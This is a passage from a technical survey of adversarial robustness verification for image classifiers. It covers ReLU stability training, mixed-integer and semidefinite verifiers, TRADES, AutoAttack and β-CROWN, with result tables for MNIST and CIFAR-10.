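Adversarial training can make verification easier as a side effect. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a linear network. If the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, the worst perturbation lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights and tends to drive many of them to zero.

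The first layer of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of those had a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than set dim pixels to zero. For example, if a filter computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and the perturbation radius is 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which keeps the ReLU off, and a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, which keeps it on. The neurons for both pixels are therefore stable, and a verifier wouldn't need to split either.

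### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

To find out how much can be proved about such networks, Tjeng and colleagues translated the whole verification problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Off-the-shelf solvers exist for these programs. Everything in a ReLU network is already linear except the kinks, so only the unstable neurons need special treatment. For a neuron with input v between l and u, and output y, the program includes a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

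y ≥ 0

y ≥ v

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0 and the second requires v to be at most 0, so the neuron is off. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal v and the first requires v to be at least 0, so the neuron is on. Other constraints keep each pixel within the box and require some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the image is certified.

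If a can be any number from 0 to 1, the four constraints become the triangle relaxation. The solver uses branch and bound, starting with this relaxed problem and then fixing individual a's at 0 or 1.

Much of the verifier's speed comes from finding good values of l and u before the main search. It tries interval bounds first, and solves a linear program only for neurons whose state is still unclear. On one MNIST network, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image in total. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u in the constraints with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

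They ran the verifier on networks from several training methods, with 1,200 seconds of solving time per image. The table gives percentages of the test set. "Refuted" includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The two training methods in the middle of the table use provable bounds, one from a linear program and the other from a semidefinite program.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Network | Proved | Refuted | Open |
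|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | Small convolutional | 92.79 | 4.21 | 3.00 |
| | Adversarial | Two hidden layers of 200 | 90.26 | 9.74 | 0 |
| | Linear-program bounds | Small convolutional | 95.62 | 4.38 | 0 |
| | Semidefinite bounds | One hidden layer of 500 | 69.19 | 14.36 | 16.45 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Linear-program bounds | Small convolutional | 74.21 | 25.79 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Linear-program bounds | Small convolutional | 49.80 | 49.84 | 0.36 |
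| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear-program bounds | Residual | 22.40 | 77.29 | 0.31 |

In the first two rows, the verifier decided every image for one network and 97% for the other. This is only limited evidence against the claim that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks. The two networks have 400 and 4,804 ReLUs, far fewer than CNN7, and the radius is the smaller of the two that researchers use on MNIST. Tjeng and colleagues also trained both networks with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so neither result applies to adversarial training alone.

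Even with the penalty, the adversarially trained convolutional network was much harder to verify than a network with the same design trained on linear-program bounds. It had 546 neurons per image that the verifier couldn't prove stable, compared with 121 for the other network, and verification took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. The adversarially trained network isn't necessarily less robust, because its true robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%, while the other network's is exactly 95.62%.

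The semidefinite network took even longer to verify, at 312 seconds, although it had only 298 possibly unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of its weights were close to zero, so they set the smallest 80% in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero and rescaled the rest, without retraining. Clean error rose by only 0.04 points, but the share of images left undecided fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and the share proved safe rose to 81.74%. Most of the undecided images had evidently been safe, and tiny weights that hardly affected the network's answers had slowed the proofs.

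An exact verifier that runs to completion is also the strongest possible attack. It found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for others where PGD had failed. On a network trained with linear-program bounds at radius 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, while the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD failed mostly on images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the box of allowed perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to build a network that appears robust under PGD but is not.

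### Changing the weights and neurons while keeping the training

Xiao and colleagues, including Mądry, used the same verifier to find out what makes adversarially trained networks hard to verify. They used PGD training throughout, with the small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, and added four changes one after another.

The first was an ℓ1 penalty. The second set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. The third removed ReLUs that rarely switch, replacing a neuron with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images and letting its input through unchanged if it was off for fewer than 10%.

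The fourth change was a penalty on unstable neurons, which they call RS Loss. For each ReLU, with lower bound l and upper bound u on its input, training adds a small multiple of

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, u·l is positive, and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, u·l is negative, and the penalty rises towards +1 as the range widens. For example, a neuron with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 has a penalty of −0.24. Shifting its range down by 1, to l = −2.5 and u = −0.5, makes the neuron stable and lowers the penalty to −0.98. The penalty changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient, unlike a count of unstable neurons.

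The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, so this term directly optimizes quantities that a verifier computes, which the attack's loss cannot do. However, it acts only on the hidden neurons and does not reward a provably positive margin at the output.

The table below shows the results on MNIST at radius 0.1. Accuracies are percentages, and the last two columns are averages per image. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

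| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17 | 95.04 | 19.00 | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 99.00 | 95.25 | 82.17 | 505 | 22.0 |
| + small weights removed | 98.99 | 95.38 | 89.13 | 503 | 11.7 |
| + rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 | 278 | 6.4 |
| + stability penalty | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 | 101 | 0.5 |

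Accuracy under PGD attack hardly changes from the first network to the last, and clean accuracy falls by half a point, but certified accuracy rises from 19% to 94%.

The top row rests on less evidence than the others. Xiao and colleagues checked only the first 100 images for that network, because each could take up to an hour, and the verifier timed out on 77 of them. They checked the other networks on the full test set, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Because timeouts count towards the average and the limits differed, the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds isn't a like-for-like speed-up. The comparison of certified accuracy is more reliable, because the first network scored far lower even with a time limit thirty times as long.

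Some of the 77 undecided images may also have adversarial examples, but probably few do. On the last network, where the verifier decided all but 0.05% of images, true robust accuracy was less than one point below accuracy under PGD.

The steps partly separate the effect of sparser weights from that of fewer unstable neurons. The ℓ1 penalty removed two thirds of the unstable neurons and also made the weights sparser, so its effect could come from either. Removing small weights left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, yet it halved the solving time and raised certified accuracy by seven points. Sparsity therefore helps by itself, because the solver has fewer variables. The stability penalty then cut solving time thirteenfold, mostly by reducing the number of unstable neurons. With a stronger stability penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without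 the penalty, verification was 65 times faster, and clean accuracy was one point lower.

### Larger radii and CIFAR-10

At the other radii, Xiao and colleagues compared networks that had the first three changes, with and without the stability penalty. "Not refuted" is the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example, including images on which it timed out.

| Dataset and radius | Stability penalty | Clean | Under PGD | Not refuted | Certified | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) |
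|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | No | 98.40 | 93.14 | 90.71 | 86.45 | 198 | 9.4 |
| | Yes | 98.10 | 93.14 | 89.98 | 89.79 | 108 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 97.75 | 91.64 | 83.83 | 77.99 | 161 | 11.8 |
| | Yes | 97.33 | 92.05 | 81.70 | 80.68 | 102 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64 | 51.58 | 50.23 | 45.53 | 360 | 21.8 |
| | Yes | 61.12 | 49.92 | 47.79 | 45.93 | 234 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69 | 31.28 | 33.46 | 7.09 | 666 | 82.9 |
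| | Yes | 40.45 | 26.78 | 22.74 | 20.27 | 54 | 22.3 |

PGD greatly overstated robustness on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The network trained with the stability penalty had 92.05% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, but the verifier found adversarial examples that the attack had missed for about one image in ten. These lower the network's robust accuracy to at most 81.70%. Part of the gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy at this radius was therefore due to a weak attack, and a better verifier could not have certified those images.

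On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell by ten points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one. This makes sense, since a neuron that never switches within any image's box is less able to respond to fine detail. At 2/255, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points.

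The number of unstable neurons also doesn't reliably predict how long verification takes. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with the penalty had 54 unstable neurons and took 22 seconds per image to verify, while the MNIST network at 0.1 had 101 and took half a second. Xiao and colleagues report that some images took a long time to solve despite having few unstable neurons, and they didn't find out why.

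Network size is the main limit on this approach, because robust training benefits from large networks, as Mądry and colleagues found, but large networks are harder to verify exactly. Xiao and colleagues also trained a six-layer network with the stability penalty on MNIST at 0.3. Its PGD accuracy was 93.25%, a point higher than the small network's. But its certified accuracy was 59.60% on the first 1,000 images, compared with 80.68% for the small network on the full test set. The verifier timed out on 24% of the six-layer network's images.

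The CIFAR-10 networks that Xiao and colleagues could verify were weak classifiers. At 2/255, their network with the stability penalty was more than 27 points less accurate on clean images than the PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH. Training on provable bounds already gave better results at the time. The best such network they cite at this radius had 68.28% clean accuracy and 53.89% certified accuracy, both higher than theirs.

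## TRADES on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, so their loss doesn't distinguish a network's mistakes on clean images from the mistakes an attacker causes. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method whose training loss has a separate term for each kind of mistake and a weight that sets the balance between them.

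### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of images for which at least one point in the box gets the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues split it in two. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary, so that some permitted perturbation changes the answer. No image can count towards both, so

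robust error = natural error + boundary error

The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 classifies 84.92% of clean test images correctly. Croce and Hein measured its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.08% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which introduced the attack. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error under AutoAttack is 84.92 − 53.08 = 31.84%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 12.86% and its boundary error is 43.10%. Compared with that network, the TRADES network has about two points more natural error and about eleven points less boundary error.

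The natural error on the test set is exact, but an attack gives only a lower bound on the boundary error and an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### The bound and the training loss

A count of errors has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both counts with losses that are never smaller than the counts. Their proof covers the two-class case, in which the network outputs one score f(x), whose sign is the predicted class, and the label y is +1 or −1. One suitable loss is the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), which is at least 1 when t ≤ 0.

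If a perturbed input x′ changes the predicted class, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs. Their product is negative, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive number λ. Taking the largest value of this loss in each box and averaging over the images therefore gives at least the boundary error. For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues used an earlier theorem that relates error counts to losses. With the hinge loss, the two parts add up to

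robust error − R* ≤ (L − L*) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

Here R* is the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve, L is the average of φ(y·f(x)) on clean images, and L* is the lowest possible value of L. The bound holds for every network and every distribution of images. Zhang and colleagues also proved that it can't be improved in general, because in some cases the two sides are arbitrarily close.

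R* and L* don't depend on the network, so training can ignore them. For ten classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with cross-entropy (CE):

min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the class probabilities at x′ differ from those at x. The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES also penalises changes in the output around images the network misclassifies.

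Zhang and colleagues define D as the cross-entropy between the two outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the classes and is zero when the probabilities p and q agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.33 with a weight of 1 and 1.46 with a weight of 6. With the weight of 6, more than nine tenths of the loss comes from the change in output, even though the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly. Madry's method would give a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

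TRADES finds x′ by PGD but starts from a different point. The divergence has its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD could not move from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step. They then take 10 steps of size 0.007 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, or 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST at radius 0.3.

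### What the weight does

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the radius. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within the radius of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. A weight (1/λ) near zero leads to the first classifier, and a very large weight leads to the second.

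They also varied the weight on real images, using a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1 and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Weight (1/λ) | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 99.38 | 92.18 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
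| 0.4 | 99.35 | 93.21 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 99.29 | 95.45 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 99.24 | 95.57 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the regularization weight from 0.1 to 5 roughly doubles the natural error, from 8.69% to 18.28%, and halves the boundary error measured with PGD, from 64.78% to 31.08%. The trade-off is much worse at high weights than at low ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises accuracy under attack by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two, while going from 3 to 5 raises accuracy under attack by one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

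### Original results and AutoAttack

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same wide residual network as Madry and colleagues. Under a 20-step PGD attack, TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 56.61% accuracy, compared with 47.04% for Madry's PGD training. With a weight of 1, TRADES was more accurate both on clean images (88.64% to 87.30%) and under attack (49.14% to 47.04%). On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, TRADES reached 96.07% under a 40-step attack and PGD training reached 96.01%. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figures slightly, to 56.43% on CIFAR-10 and 95.60% on MNIST.

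Running the same attack for longer does little if the attack itself has a weakness. Croce and Hein identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as weaknesses. The gradient of this loss can vanish when the network is very confident. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but it can make the gradient so small that it rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

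AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has stopped rising often enough, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss runs once against each of nine rival classes. In its basic form, this loss divides the margin against the strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if every score is 100 times larger.
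- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine rival classes as targets.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks that have no random components and measured a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

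The TRADES networks remained fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and Auto-PGD with the new loss alone reduced it to 53.10%. The network from Mądry and colleagues also lost three points, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. On MNIST, the TRADES network fell from 95.60% to about 92.8%. Square Attack, a random search, was the strongest of the four attacks there and found adversarial examples that 1,000 steps of PGD had missed. Croce and Hein also cite a network trained for provable robustness that has a certified accuracy of 93.32% on MNIST at the same radius, so it is certain to be more robust than the TRADES network on this test set.

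RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its table from late 2020 ranks the TRADES network 19th on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 53.08% robust accuracy and a note that the radius of 0.031 is about 7.9/255. *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of a later, undated table in which the 34th network has 58.09%, so TRADES must rank below 34th. The highest RobustBench figure that CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* listed in May 2026 was 71.1%, for a network that Peng and colleagues published in 2023. CodeSOTA lists only three networks, so RobustBench's leader may have a higher figure.

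### Why the theorem gives no certificate

The right-hand side of the bound contains the true maximum over the box. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so substituting the PGD value may make the inequality false.

Take a single input that may vary between −1 and 1, with the clean image at x = 0 and the correct label +1. Let the score be

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(2 − 40·|x − 0.8|)

A ReLU network can compute this, since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). The score is 1 except within 0.05 of x = 0.8, where it dips to −1, so the box contains an adversarial example. The TRADES search starts a few thousandths from zero, where the score is flat and the gradient is zero, so it never moves. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the search returns a maximum of φ(1) = 0, while the true maximum is φ(−1) = 2. The image adds 1 to the count of boundary errors, which exceeds the returned value of 0 but not the true maximum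 of 2.

Trained networks do not necessarily contain dips like this one, and the AutoAttack results suggest that the TRADES networks contain few that a stronger search can find. But TRADES enforces smoothness only at the points its attack reaches and does not check the rest of the box.

Zhang and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST by training a network to tell ones from threes at radius 0.1. They estimated the maximum with 20 steps of PGD, and the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007 for each of four values of λ. This difference measures how tight the bound is only at the points PGD found. Even an exact maximum would limit only the average error rate, without identifying which images are safe. The theorem covers only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues call the ten-class loss a heuristic extension.

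### A verifier on TRADES networks

Zhang and colleagues tested their networks with attacks but not with a verifier. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) tried to certify networks trained with TRADES. They trained a six-layer convolutional network with a TRADES weight of 6 and compared it with the same design trained by IBP, SABR and their own method. Their method keeps the two-part structure of the TRADES loss but replaces the attack with a penalty on the size of a region that provably contains all the network's outputs.

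Their verifier encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, a shape built from a centre and a set of line segments. Neurons that depend on the same pixel share a segment, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. The verifier makes one pass through the network without splitting any neurons.

The table gives average percentages for the best three of five training runs.

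| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TRADES | 99.40 | 98.40 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 97.76 | 96.32 | 95.58 |
| | SABR | 97.94 | 95.84 | 92.80 |
| | Set-based | 98.76 | 97.52 | 95.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TRADES | 82.96 | 67.35 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 46.54 | 42.13 | 36.83 |
| | SABR | 54.20 | 48.04 | 39.96 |
| | Set-based | 63.87 | 55.17 | 37.79 |

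TRADES was the most accurate method on clean images and under attack on both datasets, but the verifier certified none of its images. The CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack are probably too high for all four methods, because the test attack's step size of 0.01 was larger than the radius of 0.0078.

On MNIST, the region enclosing the TRADES network's outputs was on average 58 times as large as the IBP network's. Yet the TRADES network had by far the smallest Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, of the four networks. This is consistent with TRADES making the network's outputs smoother without tightening the verifier's bounds.

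Koller and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which they could certify each of the first 1,000 MNIST test images. The average was 0.07 for TRADES and 0.19 for IBP, so the TRADES network can be certified at small radii, though not at the standard one. The largest value for TRADES was 0.109, which is hard to reconcile with 0.00% certified at 0.1. They used a smaller network for some other experiments and don't specify which network they used here.

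A zero from this verifier is weaker evidence than a zero from branch and bound, so a complete verifier might prove some of the TRADES network's answers robust. It would probably prove very few, judging by results for PGD-trained networks such as De Palma's CIFAR-10 teachers.

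## Stronger verifiers applied to adversarially trained networks

Koller and colleagues' one-pass verifier certified no images for the TRADES networks, but more powerful verifiers, which lose less precision, have certified a large share of images for small adversarially trained networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how far a verifier can get by improving its linear bounds alone. Most fast verifiers replace the bent graph of each ReLU with a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains it, because a computer can efficiently minimise a margin over such a region. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the smallest such region is the triangle relaxation.

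A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can therefore do no better than the full triangle at every neuron, with the tightest l and u this method can produce. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that the dual problem, in which a verifier optimises a weight for each constraint instead of the neurons' values, has the same limit.

Fast verifiers fall short of the barrier because they keep only one lower line and estimate l and u with little computation. To measure the shortfall, Salman and colleagues computed the barrier. Layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lowest possible input and one for its highest, and then one for each margin. Their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

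The table shows MNIST results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each network was trained at the radius in its row. The exact solver is the mixed-integer verifier from Tjeng and colleagues, run with a one-hour limit. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent.

| Training and radius | Under PGD | Fast linear bounds | Best linear relaxation | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
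| Adversarial, 0.03 | 95.83 | 86.60 | 89.96 | 94.22 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 93.94 | 66.91 | 76.71 | 88.62 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 |
| Linear-program bounds, 0.1 | 86.61 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 |

At a radius of 0.1, the best linear relaxation certifies ten percentage points more images than the fast bounds on the adversarially trained network. The exact solver certifies another 27 points. The network is robust on those additional images, but no verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately could prove it. For the network trained on provable bounds, the same difference is less than three points.

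Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius they could certify on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest adversarial perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. PGD can miss smaller perturbations, so the true gap may be narrower. Li and colleagues' factor of 1.5 to 5 probably comes from this experiment, although they describe it as a comparison with complete verification.

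Verifiers can get past the barrier in several ways. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, and its fast algorithm beat the strongest possible algorithm that stays within the barrier. Other verifiers track how neurons vary together, or split unstable neurons into cases.

### What a semidefinite relaxation keeps

Take two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

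C = ReLU(p + q)

D = ReLU(p − q)

The largest possible value of C + D is 2. Interval bounds allow each neuron to reach 2, so they give an upper bound of 4. The triangle relaxation uses the upper lines C ≤ 0.5(p + q + 2) and D ≤ 0.5(p − q + 2), which add up to p + 2, so it gives an upper bound of 3.

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The output y equals ReLU(v) if y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0, because the last condition forces y to be either 0 or v. In the example, this means that C² = C(p + q) and D² = D(p − q). Write S for C + D and T for C − D. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

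S² − 2pS = q² − (T − q)²

The right-hand side is at most 1, because q² is at most 1 and a square is never negative. Since p is also at most 1, S² − 2S ≤ 1, so S can't exceed 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is much closer to the true maximum of 2.

The proof depends on products such as qC and qD, which link the neurons to the inputs and to each other. Interval bounds and separate linear bounds contain no such products. A semidefinite relaxation has a variable for the product of every pair of neurons. It requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, which means the square of any weighted sum of neurons cannot be negative.

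The result is still a relaxation, because the products may be averages over several inputs rather than values from a single input. This is why the bound in the example gets no tighter than 2.41. Salman and colleagues note that a semidefinite relaxation can be looser than a linear one when a layer has only one neuron.

### Certifying a network with 10,000 neurons

Because of the matrix, a standard solver for semidefinite verification needs memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons, which is about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to avoid storing the matrix. A network is "verification-agnostic" if nothing in its training was designed to make it easier to verify.

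Their solver works on the dual problem. The proof above added two constraints with equal weights, which were easy to choose by hand. In a larger network, the solver has to search for good weights, but any non-negative weights give a valid bound. It can therefore stop at any point and still have a proof.

For a given set of weights, the constraints and the score difference (rival minus correct) combine into a single quadratic expression in the neurons' values. Suppose we rescale the N neurons to lie between −1 and 1. If c is the constant part of the expression and μ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that represents the rest, the rival's score exceeds the correct one by at most

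c + ½(N + 1) · max(0, μ)

This holds because a vector made of 1 and N values between −1 and 1 has a squared length of at most N + 1, and a matrix can stretch a vector by no more than its largest eigenvalue. If the bound is negative, the rival class can't score higher than the correct one. Dathathri and colleagues add another weight for each neuron, which makes the search smoother.

Each step of the search estimates the eigenvector for μ, uses it to find which changes to the weights would lower the bound, and sets any negative weights to zero. The estimate only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. An estimate takes a fraction of a second, while an exact calculation takes about five minutes. The solver needs the exact calculation only for the final certificate.

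Dathathri and colleagues ran their verifier for 60,000 steps on convolutional networks for MNIST and 150,000 steps on those for CIFAR-10. Checking one image against one rival class took up to three hours on a single GPU.

One of the two convolutional designs tested had about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 weights, and the other had about 20,000 neurons and 2 million weights. The table gives percentages of the same 500 test images. The last two columns show certified accuracy.

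| Dataset and radius | Neurons | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Linear program | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 10,000 | Adversarial | 99.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | Half clean, half adversarial | 74.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| | 20,000 | Adversarial | 80.3 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |
| | 20,000 | Adversarial, at 4.4/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 20.4 | 46.0 |

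The MNIST result is the clearest counterexample to the claim that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues had certified only 19% of images at this radius on a very similar network with half as many neurons, using an exact solver for up to an hour per image. Both networks had about 95% accuracy under PGD, so the verifier probably caused most of the earlier failure.

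Dathathri and colleagues describe the rise from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10 as a result for adversarial training, but their main table lists it for a network trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss. A second table lists the same two figures for a purely adversarially trained network of the same design but with a different clean accuracy, so one pair is probably a copying error.

The method did less well at larger radii. On MNIST at 0.3, it certified 43.4% of images for the 10,000-neuron design, which had 80.0% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certified 18.0%, where accuracy under PGD was 30.6%. Its bounds also loosened as networks grew, and in preliminary experiments Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap kept widening beyond 20,000 neurons.

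### Branch and bound with optimised linear bounds

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) went back to linear bounds in *Beta-CROWN* and combined them with very fast branching. Their method, β-CROWN, builds on CROWN, which passes linear bounds backwards through a network from the margin to the input. β-CROWN became part of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

Splitting a neuron gives a verifier extra information that CROWN can't fully use. The margin from the first section, m(x) = 0.1 + A − B with A = ReLU(x + 0.5) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the problem. Suppose the verifier splits on A and takes the case where A is off, so that x + 0.5 ≤ 0. Using the upper line for B,

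m(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.25(x + 1)

This case contains only inputs up to −0.5, but CROWN minimises over the whole box. It therefore picks x = 1 and returns −0.4. A linear-programming solver could take the restriction into account, but it is slow and runs poorly on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the restriction to the bound instead:

m(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.25(x + 1) + β(x + 0.5), for any β ≥ 0

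Within this case, the new term is never positive, so the inequality still holds. With β = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.025.

The bound is still negative because the upper line for B is computed as if B's input could reach 0.5. The same trick corrects that range. In this case, subtracting x + 0.5 from B's input can only raise it, and the result is (x − 0.5) − (x + 0.5) = −1. B's input is therefore at most −1, so B is off and the margin is exactly 0.1. When A is on, the bound improves in the same way, from −0.4 to −0.025 and then to 0.1.

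Some combinations of splits, such as A off with B on, contain no inputs. Increasing the multipliers then raises the bound without limit, so the verifier discards the case.

In a full network, β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient ascent. If the neurons' ranges are fixed, the best settings give the same bound as the linear program. β-CROWN can also improve those ranges, and can then give a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps them fixed.

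Each case still has the weaknesses of a linear relaxation, but the verifier can process many cases at once. On one CIFAR-10 benchmark, β-CROWN processed an average of 208,000 cases in 118 seconds per problem, while an older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs processed about 1,000 cases in 2,368 seconds. β-CROWN therefore processed roughly 4,000 times as many cases per second.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the networks from Dathathri and colleagues, using the first 200 test images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, except in the last two columns. The semidefinite figures are those Dathathri and colleagues reported on their own samples.

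| Dataset and radius | Neurons and training | CROWN | Semidefinite | β-CROWN | Under attack | β-CROWN, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10,000, adversarial | 1.0 | 43.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000, adversarial | 35.5 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 5.8 |
| | 10,000, half and half | 23.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| | 20,000, adversarial | 21.5 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 32.2 |
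| | 20,000, adversarial at 4.4/255 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 11.6 |

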